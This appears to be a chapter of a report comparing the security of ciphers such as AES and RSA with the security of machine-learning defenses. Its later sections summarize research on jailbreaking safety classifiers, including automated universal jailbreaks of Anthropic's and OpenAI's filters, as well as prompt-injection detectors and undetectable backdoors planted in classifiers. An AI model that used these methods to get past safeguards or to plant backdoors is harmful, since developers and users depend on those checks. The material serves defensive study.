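Some ciphers are static defenses that have survived decades of attack. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. The algorithm of the most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has not changed since NIST (2001) published it, although NIST revised the document in 2023. Web browsers, Wi-Fi, phone networks and bank cards use AES, so a break would be extremely valuable. Anyone can read how the cipher works, yet nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

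### How much work would it take to break AES?

AES encrypts 128 bits at a time. It repeats one scrambling step, called a round, 10 times with a 128-bit key, 12 times with a 192-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key.

The simplest attack is to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe.

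*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) gave the first attack to beat this on the full 128-bit cipher, in about 2¹²⁶·¹ steps. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) lists a later version that takes 2¹²⁵·⁸⁷. That is about four times faster than trying every key, but the same machine would still need over two trillion years. The attack also requires 2⁷² blocks of data encrypted under the target's key, or about 76 billion terabytes. It still searches through all the keys and saves work only by skipping some of the rounds for each one, so Mouha expects this method to speed up the search by no more than a small constant factor.

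Cryptographers do better against shortened versions of AES. When Bogdanov and colleagues wrote, cryptographers had already spent over a decade trying to improve on attacks that reached seven of the ten rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the attack was 200 to 800 times better than earlier ones and cost about $100,000 in computing. It still covers only seven rounds, and SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* adds that it needs an impractical amount of data. The three remaining rounds are the cipher's security margin. Mouha warns against treating such a margin as a full measure of security, but this one has not shrunk in 25 years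 of public attacks.

### What does this security depend on?

#### A public design

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design shared by millions of devices can't stay secret for long. Publishing it also lets experts look for weaknesses before anyone relies on it. NIST chose AES through an open competition, in which cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's entries. In 2000 it selected Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

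#### A secret that the defender can replace

The only secret in AES is the key. The defender picks each key at random, so an attacker who steals one learns nothing about the others. If a key leaks, the defender picks a new one and keeps the same cipher. AES is a static defense even though its users change keys often, because the algorithm doesn't change in response to attacks.

#### An exact definition of success

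NIST said in its call for candidates that it would judge each cipher partly by how far its output was "indistinguishable from a random permutation on the input block". We can picture this as a game. A referee flips a coin to choose between AES with a random key and a random rule that gives each possible block a different output. The attacker submits blocks, sees the outputs, uses them to choose more blocks, and then guesses which one the referee chose. The cipher fails if the attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time.

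This definition covers many kinds of attack, because an attacker who could recover the key or predict how the cipher would encrypt a new block could easily win the game. So if nobody can win the game, the cipher also resists those attacks.

The definition also covers only attackers who see a limited number of blocks and face one key drawn at random. Mouha lists an attack on the full AES with a 256-bit key that takes 2⁹⁹·⁵ steps instead of about 2²⁵⁴, but the attacker must see data encrypted under several keys with a known mathematical relationship. Users who draw each key at random don't give attackers that opportunity.

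#### A claim about every efficient attacker

As Nasr and colleagues note, cryptographers typically define security against all attackers within some computing limit, whatever strategy they use. The limit might be a running time that is polynomial in the key length. Doubling the key length from 128 to 256 bits might multiply such an attacker's work by eight, while the number of possible keys grows from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶.

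A claim like this covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, so no list of failed attacks can prove it. Cryptographers need some other reason to believe it.

#### Reductions to hard problems

One such reason is a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve. RSA, an encryption method widely used on the internet, gives a simple example. Its public key includes a large odd number n, and each message is represented as a number m smaller than n. Without knowing m, anyone can turn the encrypted form of m into the encrypted form of 2m, or of 2m − n if 2m is larger than n.

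Suppose someone has a device that takes a number m encrypted with RSA and reveals only whether m is odd or even. RSA lets us double m modulo the public number n without decrypting it, and we can then use the device on the result. If 2m is less than n, the result is even. Otherwise the result is 2m − n, which is odd because n is odd. This tells us whether m is in the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to n. Doubling again narrows it to a quarter, and after about 1,024 uses with a 1,024-bit n we know m exactly. The device could therefore decrypt any message encrypted with that key, so if decrypting RSA without the private key is hard, finding whether m is odd or even is also hard.

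A reduction guarantees security only if the problem behind it is hard, and AES has no reduction of its own. Confidence in AES comes from 25 years of failed attacks, and cryptographers use reductions to show that larger systems are secure if AES is. Some cryptographers doubt how much reductions help in practice. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, points out that many schemes described as provably secure have failed, and that nobody has measured whether they fail less often than other schemes.

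#### A gap that grows with the key

Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES increases the number of rounds from 10 to 14, so the user does about 40% more work, while the number of keys an attacker has to search grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

This gap was too small in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which came before AES. According to UNCG's course handout *The Advanced Encryption Standard*, the design of DES resisted attack well. But its key had only 56 bits, so the machine described above could try every key in less than a tenth of a second. DES became insecure mainly because computers got faster, and a longer key solved that problem.

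### Cryptographers underestimated adaptive attackers too

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an adaptive attack on a common way of using RSA. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed how to decrypt a message using a server that revealed only whether messages had the right format.

In the PKCS #1 version 1.5 format, the sender puts two fixed bytes, then at least eight random nonzero bytes, then a zero byte before the message, and encrypts the result. If a server decrypts a message and finds the wrong format, it might return an error, which gives the attacker one bit of information. Bleichenbacher noted that people often considered attacks of this general type only a theoretical weakness, because they seemed to require a device that would decrypt anything the attacker chose.

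Real messages use numbers hundreds of digits long, but this example uses small ones. Let n be 1,000, and suppose the server accepts only hidden numbers from 20 to 29. The attacker has intercepted a valid message, so its hidden number must be in that range. As with doubling, the attacker can multiply the hidden number by any number without knowing what it is, and the result wraps around at 1,000. The attacker multiplies by 2, 3, 4 and so on, sending each result to the server, which rejects them all until it accepts the result for 78.

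The attacker then tries the ten candidates. The hidden number can't be 25, for example, because 25 × 78 is 1,950, which wraps around to 950, and the server would have rejected that. But 26 × 78 is 2,028, which wraps around to 28, an acceptable result. No other candidate gives one, so the hidden number is 26.

With a real key, each accepted message only partly narrows the range, and the attacker uses the new range to choose the next multipliers. Bleichenbacher estimated that attacking a 1,024-bit key would take about a million messages, and his tests took between 300,000 and 2 million. Another researcher checked three web servers that used SSL, which protected web traffic at the time, and two leaked enough information for the attack.

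Nobody had found a fast way to break RSA itself, but the server leaked information that its designers hadn't counted as part of the attacker's access. Some image defenses failed in a similar way, because their designers had assumed a weaker attacker than they eventually faced.

#### Stronger definitions

Bleichenbacher recommended encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can get other messages decrypted. This kind of security is defined by another guessing game. The attacker chooses two messages and receives one of them encrypted. The attacker may then request the decryption of any other ciphertext, choosing each request after seeing the earlier answers, and must guess which of the two messages was encrypted.

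Cryptographers already had suitable designs. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had presented one at a conference in 1994, and version 2 of the PKCS #1 standard adopted it. The attack gave engineers a practical reason to switch to the new version. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* reports that users who wanted to keep the old version received patches.

Some servers stayed vulnerable for another two decades. In December 2017, according to the software company Paragon Initiative Enterprises, researchers built on Bleichenbacher's work to sign a message with Facebook's private RSA key. Similar delays may occur in machine learning, since even a well-understood fix protects only the systems whose owners install it.

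### How many ciphers have failed?

Judging cryptography by AES alone would be misleading, because AES is one of the designs that survived. Bernstein looked at what happened to 69 designs that NIST accepted in 2017 for a competition to find post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. He called a design broken if its smallest version turned out to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key.

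| Designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Not broken by the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| First-round designs that NIST selected for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Researchers demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken designs. Attacks on the other 13 would take an estimated 2³⁵ to 2¹²¹ operations. At least one designer also repeated the mistake of underestimating an adaptive attacker. HILA5's designer claimed that it was secure even if an attacker could get chosen messages decrypted, but an attack broke that claim with fewer than 6,000 queries.

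Two designs failed long after NIST's first round. A researcher recovered a secret key for Rainbow, a signature scheme, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Other researchers broke the smallest standard version of SIKE, an encryption scheme, in about ten minutes on a single processor core, a few weeks after NIST chose it for the fourth round.

NIST's selection didn't lower the failure rate. Of the 20 unbroken designs that NIST dropped after the first round, only two later failed. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favored faster designs, or that the selected designs attracted more attacks. The failures also weren't all separate, because one attack broke four related designs. Bernstein had his own entries in the competition and has gone to court for NIST's records, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he lists the attack behind each break.

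Bernstein cites an estimate, based on the 15 entries in the AES competition, that about a third of such ciphers are publicly broken within a year.

Some cryptographic methods failed after years of wide use. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. In practice, two different files should never have the same fingerprint. In 2004 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found two inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI did the same for SHA-1.

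New ciphers therefore fail often, though less often than the academic defenses in earlier sections, and cryptographers usually find the failures before release. None of the 21 designs broken in NIST's first round became a standard, whereas many machine-learning defenses faced their first serious attack only after publication.

#### Sound ciphers in faulty software

A good cipher can also fail because of the software or hardware around it. Mouha describes attackers who learn about a key from how long a computation takes, or who cause errors in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. He also lists Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that let attackers steal secret keys over the internet, including AES keys, without finding any weakness in AES. Anthropic says the first flaws its model found in cryptographic libraries were programming errors of this general kind, and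 that it found mathematical weaknesses only later.

#### AI as the attacker

AI models now also attack the mathematics of new designs. HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, had withstood more than two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000. SC Media reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small test version, in under four hours on a 96-core server. No production system used HAWK.

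Full-strength ciphers have done better so far. IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado* reports that Meta's AI models tried 17 strategies against the full version of AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds, and all of them failed. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that a statistical test reached four rounds on a weakened version, twice as many as before.

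In late November 2026 Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Researchers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A review group of 21 cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards, according to AFP's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. But Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, told AFP that "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed.

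### What does machine learning lack?

A classifier has no good equivalent of a key. It has to label photographs that anyone might take, and these contain no secret. A developer can hide the classifier's weights, but replacing them means training a new model, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, as Carlini and Wagner found when they copied a detector. Fresh random numbers can't serve as a key either, because an attacker can average over many random draws.

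Machine learning also rarely has an exact definition of a correct answer, and without one designers can't prove that no attacker will succeed. The perturbation ball is defined exactly, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes within it alter what a picture shows. For language models, people or other models have to judge whether an answer is harmful.

But an exact definition isn't enough. Go has exact rules for winning, and KataGo still lost. A Go program has no secret for its opponent to guess, and no known way to make an opponent's training exponentially harder.

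The clearest difference between ciphers and machine-learning defenses is how much work it takes to break them. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can rely on the attacker's limited computing power, as ciphers do, but they argue that a defense isn't truly secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. In *Claudini*, each final attack on OpenAI's safeguard model had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or about 2⁵⁸. The best known attack on AES with a 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁵·⁸⁷ encryptions, each of which involves many operations, so it needs at least 10²⁰ times as much work. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs more than $14,000, which is an obstacle for many people, but a company or a government could easily pay it.

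Developers also don't know how to widen the gap with little effort. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and many attacks still succeed. KataGo's defensive training took much less compute than the attacks on it, but that advantage was a fixed multiple. In a cipher, by contrast, each extra key bit doubles the work of guessing the key, and the designer can add 128 bits.

### What could machine learning borrow?

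The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors have applied these tools to machine learning, mostly to show what attackers could do. She co-wrote the proof that a filter weaker than the model it protects can miss hidden requests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which she wrote with Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company can then get the label it wants for any input by changing the input slightly so that it carries a valid signature.

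If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester who only submits inputs and reads the answers can tell this classifier from an honest one, so a client can't rule out such a backdoor by testing alone. With the key, the dishonest company can find an adversarial example near any input, which gives it the kind of work gap that defenders want.

A machine-learning defender can also benefit from computational hardness, at least in a specially designed task. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2020), Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody built tasks in which no classifier could resist an attacker with unlimited computing power, but one could resist every efficient attacker. Roughly, each input carries a cryptographic signature on its correct label, stored in a form that survives small changes. The classifier reads the signature, and an efficient attacker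 can't forge one for a different label.

Photographs of cats and stop signs don't come with signed labels, so this method doesn't protect an ordinary image classifier. It could help where a trusted person or device creates the input. For example, an AI agent could require a valid signature on any instruction to move money, and ordinary code could check it. The agent might still misunderstand an unsigned email, but an attacker forging a payment order would have to defeat the signature scheme instead of the language model. CaMeL similarly uses ordinary code to check what an agent does.

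Machine learning can more easily borrow cryptographers' testing methods. NIST published its candidates' designs, set a common security target, and gave outsiders years to attack them before choosing a standard. Designers of AI defenses could do the same and state in advance how many queries an attacker may make and what counts as success. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice result also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each easy to replace. Developers could build AI safeguards this way too, but two filters trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

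## What access did the attackers have, and would a real attacker have it?

Most attackers in published work had more freedom than a criminal would have against a company's live system. Some had the model's weights, and failed attempts almost never carried a penalty. The table groups results from earlier sections by what the attacker could see.

| What the attacker could see | Target | Tries on the target | Result |
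|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nine image defenses from ICLR 2018 | No set limit | Seven failed wholly or partly |
| The network's output for any position | KataGo, June 2022 | No set limit | Adversary won 97% of games |
| A detector's confidence score | PIGuard with a Gemini agent | Up to 800 | 71% of attacks succeeded |
| Whether each attempt worked | PIGuard with a GPT-4o-mini agent | 6 | 28% succeeded |
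| The model's responses | Three commercial models | 15 | Attackers won 11% of contests |
| Nothing, because it practiced on KataGo | Leela Zero | None before the test | Adversary won 6% of games |

The targets and the definitions of success also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of access. But it shows that attackers can succeed without the weights, and that the least successful attackers had few or no tries on the real target.

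Entrants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran had no access to the model's weights either. They didn't know which model they faced or whether a defense protected it, but as a group they still beat every challenge. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it ran, whereas a criminal who plants instructions in a stranger's email usually can't see what the agent does with them.

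### Why do researchers give attackers so much?

Researchers give attackers generous access partly because they follow Kerckhoffs's principle. A defense that survives an attacker with the weights should also survive one without them, so one strong test can replace many weak ones. If an attacker with less access fails, researchers can't tell whether the defense or the limited access stopped the attack. The weights may not stay secret anyway, since thieves can steal them and developers of open models publish them.

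Designers often claim that their defenses withstand attackers with extensive access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested nine defenses with attacks that used the access their designers had claimed to withstand. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to learn whether a defense works at all, and left the question of how efficiently someone could break it for later research.

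*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), from IBM Research, argues that defenses have progressed slowly because researchers grant attackers so much access. Academic attackers may assume that they can get around any protection outside the model, so designers have to make the model itself almost perfect. A company can instead surround an imperfect model with account checks, usage limits and human review.

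*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out what access outsiders have in practice. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs, or do neither. All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible against some of the systems, but academic studies tended to assume far more queries than an outsider could make. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

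A successful attack that uses the model's weights refutes a claim that no attack works. It is much weaker evidence about whether someone will get past a particular company's system, because that also depends on how many tries they get and what happens to them when they fail.

### How much do repeated tries matter?

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

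| Attacker | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for failing | 5,000 | 99% |
| One account, with a ban after 20 attempts | 20 | 2% |
| 100 such accounts | 2,000 | 86% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three cases, so its owner can't judge the risk from the 0.1% figure alone. Bans help only if new accounts are hard to get. An attacker with about 230 accounts would have a 99% chance of success. Those accounts would cost only $230 at a dollar each, but they would be hard to get if each one needed a different passport. A better filter also helps. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker with 100 accounts would succeed only 18% of the time.

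Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers can do better than the formula predicts if they learn from their failures, as they did in the contests run by Jain and colleagues. They can also do worse, because a company that notices 100 new accounts sending similar messages may ban them all at once.

### A few hundred dollars and no bans

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and on the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. From each query, the attacker learned only whether the classifier had blocked it. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's.

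The attack found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's system and OpenAI's classifier. AISI scored the answers to new questions about biological misuse by how many specific technical details they contained. The average score against Anthropic's system rose from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with basic further prompting. The average against OpenAI's classifier was 75.6%.

AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated blocked queries would probably get an ordinary account banned. Developing the attack also took months. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it.

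Account bans could make such an attack far more expensive. Suppose a company closes an account after seven blocked queries. If its classifier blocked one query in 100, an attack with 660,000 queries would use up about 940 accounts. If it blocked half, the attack would use up about 47,000. AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, since improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough.

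### What does a failed attempt cost?

Researchers used to measure decision-only attacks by their total number of queries. But a social network that blocks indecent pictures won't mind if a user uploads a thousand holiday photographs, while a few blocked uploads can cost the user the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore wrote the attacker's cost as

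cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each query, Q_flagged is the number of queries the system flags as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query.

In six tests of existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, at least half the queries would have counted as flagged. For the Boundary Attack, the share was 84%. Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions of these attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones, then used 200 pictures to test one version on a commercial detector of indecent images.

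| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Designed to avoid flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

If each query counts as one unit and each flagged query adds another 1,000, the original attack totals 172,225 units and the new one 79,311. Debenedetti and colleagues think that counting a flagged query as 1,000 to 10,000 harmless ones is realistic for large social networks.

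The last column is an estimate, because the detector under attack was a paid service whose customers are expected to send indecent pictures and aren't punished for it. The estimate assumes that an account can survive seven flagged uploads, since Meta's published rules impose a one-day restriction after seven violations. If it is roughly right, bans would not have stopped either attack, because a determined attacker can buy 25 accounts.

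Avoiding flags was much harder when the researchers limited the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture. Their best attack of this kind cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes such attacks for not counting harmless queries, even though an attack can make millions of these for every hundred flagged queries. A website can limit total uploads as well as violations.

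### Defenses that remember earlier queries

Attackers who have only query access to an image classifier typically send many near-copies of one picture to see which changes affect the answer. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a defense that looks for this pattern in the sequence of queries to detect an attack in progress. A defense like this responds to each query based on earlier ones, so it isn't fully static, but its rule for comparing queries stays the same.

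The 2019 defense kept a separate history for each account and banned the account when it found a match, so an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. A later defense, Blacklight, keeps one history for all users and rejects a matching query whoever sends it. Its designers reported that every attack they tried failed. Blacklight clears its history once a day, and they estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack.

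Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, attacked Blacklight, the 2019 defense and two others. The researchers used each rejection to learn something about how similar two queries may be, and adjusted their later queries to match. Their best attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four defenses, whereas earlier attacks on the best defense had succeeded close to 0% of the time. The success rate stayed high when they changed the defenses in several ways.

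Three of the four defenses rejected matching queries but did not otherwise penalize the attacker, who could therefore learn from each rejection. A stricter rule would catch more attacks but also reject more honest users, such as someone who uploads five photographs of the same scene. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyzed this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these defenses can detect.

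### Practicing on a substitute

An attacker who can't risk having any queries flagged can prepare the attack on another model and use it on the target once. Debenedetti and colleagues note that these transfer attacks are perfectly stealthy but succeed less often, because the attacker hasn't fitted them to the target.

An attack developed on a substitute model is more likely to work on the target if the two models are similar. Carlini and Wagner's copy of a detector was an almost perfect substitute, but only 11.8% of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed on a different commercial model worked. An attacker can build a closer substitute by training it on the target's answers, but this requires many queries that the target would flag.

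An attacker's goal determines whether a low success rate is enough. A spammer who sends a million messages with an 11.8% success rate gets 118,000 past the filter. At the same rate, a thief with one chance to trick a bank's payment system would have about a seven-in-eight chance of failing.

### Do criminals use these methods?

There is little evidence that real attackers have such access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

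*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a list kept by the research organization MITRE. Often nobody intended harm. In some cases, academics attacked a working product to show that they could.

Criminals have little reason to use an expensive method when a cheap one works. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners longer. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, and found that only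 three gave a cost in money and none counted people's work.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of known cases doesn't prove that criminals never use gradients, because a victim usually can't tell how an attacker prepared a file. An attacker can also adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a criminal could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. Expertise is also cheaper than it was in 2022, because an AI agent can now break some published defenses for a few dollars.

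### Where can an attacker rehearse?

Attackers can test their attacks in private when the defender gives out copies of the defense. Antivirus software runs on customers' computers, so a malware author can buy it, disconnect the computer from the internet, and revise a file until the software accepts it. AVCheck sold this kind of testing as a service until Dutch and American authorities seized the site in May 2025. Its customers had decision-only access to many antivirus products and could check files without alerting the companies that make them, so they had no reason to fear a ban.

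Machine-learning classifiers are just as exposed if they run on the customer's machine. In 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus product from Cylance that relied on such a classifier. The researchers could test their own copy as often as they liked, and they announced a single method that got most of several hundred malicious files past it. Attackers can practice the same way on open language models and published filters such as PromptGuard. They can also practice on a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but the developer can watch them do it.

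Some systems give outsiders almost no way to test their attacks. Network intrusion detectors look for signs of attack in an organization's traffic, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can neither see their gradients nor query them directly. The first layers of Facebook's four-layer spam detection system block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. The system's verdict is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which message caused it. Apruzzese and colleagues call systems like this invisible, because attackers may get no feedback they can use. The drawback is that honest users may not learn why the system blocked them.

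These barriers protect only the system itself, and an attacker may be able to practice on a similar one. For example, an intruder could buy the same commercial intrusion detector, although a copy trained on another organization's traffic might behave differently.

Governments can go further and build a replica of the target. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. In January 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested it on nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear complex. The newspaper relied on unnamed intelligence and military experts, and Israel has not confirmed the account. Stuxnet targeted industrial equipment, not a classifier, but the case suggests that an attacker with a state's money and intelligence may be able to rehearse an attack even on an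 isolated system.

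## What do results about small perturbations say about real adversaries?

The image defenses in earlier sections mostly faced attackers who could change each pixel by only a few brightness levels. Spammers and thieves don't have this limit, but they often have others. For example, a malicious program still has to run, and an altered road sign has to fool a camera from many angles. A real attacker's task can therefore be easier or harder than the benchmark task.

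### Why did researchers settle on perturbation balls?

To score an attack, a researcher has to know the correct label for the altered picture. If no pixel in a photograph of a cat changes by more than eight levels, the picture nearly always still shows a cat, so the original label still applies and a computer can score thousands of attacks without asking a person. A fixed limit also lets researchers rank defenses, because every defense is tested against attacks under the same limit.

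Gilmer, Adams, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors meant the ball of small perturbations as a toy problem. It was easy to score, and they hoped its solutions would work elsewhere too.

Pictures within the ball look alike, but the ball leaves out other changes that look small to people and are numerically large, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. If a photograph of a black-and-white fence shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels at the edge of each post can change by all 255 levels, about 32 times the usual limit. The ball also leaves out an attacker who takes a new photograph instead of altering an old one.

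Researchers still use the convention. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as the stability of a model's prediction under small changes to the input.

### Which attackers need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
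|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can see | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate stream of a boxing match, which must get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A banned visitor who must pass face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

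"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no product or service whose attackers had to make invisible changes, although more than fifty defense papers had limited the attacker to small ones. Pirates streaming a fight can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it to see the fight. Some attackers would prefer a subtle change, since it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but they can use an obvious one if they can't find a subtle one.

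Defense papers often mention a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues argue that knocking the sign over or putting a bag on it is easier and more reliable, and that a car's designers must prepare for missing signs anyway. They also discuss a driver who alters a license plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. Because people can review the photographs, the driver does better to hide the plate, so that neither the software nor a reviewer can read it.

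### How well does robustness inside a ball carry over?

Engstrom and colleagues tested ordinary networks and networks adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes. They rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels. In the strictest test, a picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift.

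| Network | Unaltered pictures | Worst of 10 random versions | Worst of 775 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 80.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

On digits, the adversarial training made the network much worse at handling rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference.

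Gradient attacks also did poorly here. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) left accuracy at 62.7%, while ten random tries cut it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls irregularly as a picture rotates, so gradient steps get stuck. A tester who relied on PGD would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

Networks can learn to handle rotations if they are trained on them. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random versions of each picture, then took a vote among the trained network's predictions on several randomly moved copies. Accuracy on the strictest CIFAR-10 test rose from 3% to 82%.

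Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that attackers had failed to break when they could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits alone and changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the picture at a random angle usually fooled the network within about six tries.

#### Attacks the designers had not foreseen

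*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how well adversarial training protects a network against attacks it was not trained on, such as simulated fog and snow. In each attack, an optimizer chooses details like the brightness of individual snowflakes. A score of 100 means that a network does as well as networks trained against that attack.

An ordinary network scored 14.0 on average. Training against pixel changes of up to four levels raised the average to 42.3, but training against changes of up to 32 levels raised it only to 31.8. The second network scored higher against pixel changes themselves, at 88.1 compared with 72.1, so a designer who looked only at that score would have chosen the network with the lower average. Training against changes limited by straight-line distance gave the highest average, 50.7.

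A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, added more attacks and tested many more networks on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives each network's average accuracy under eight attacks that none of these networks had trained on.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Pixel changes up to 4 levels | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
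| ResNet-50, trained against pixel changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against straight-line distance | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against pixel changes | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

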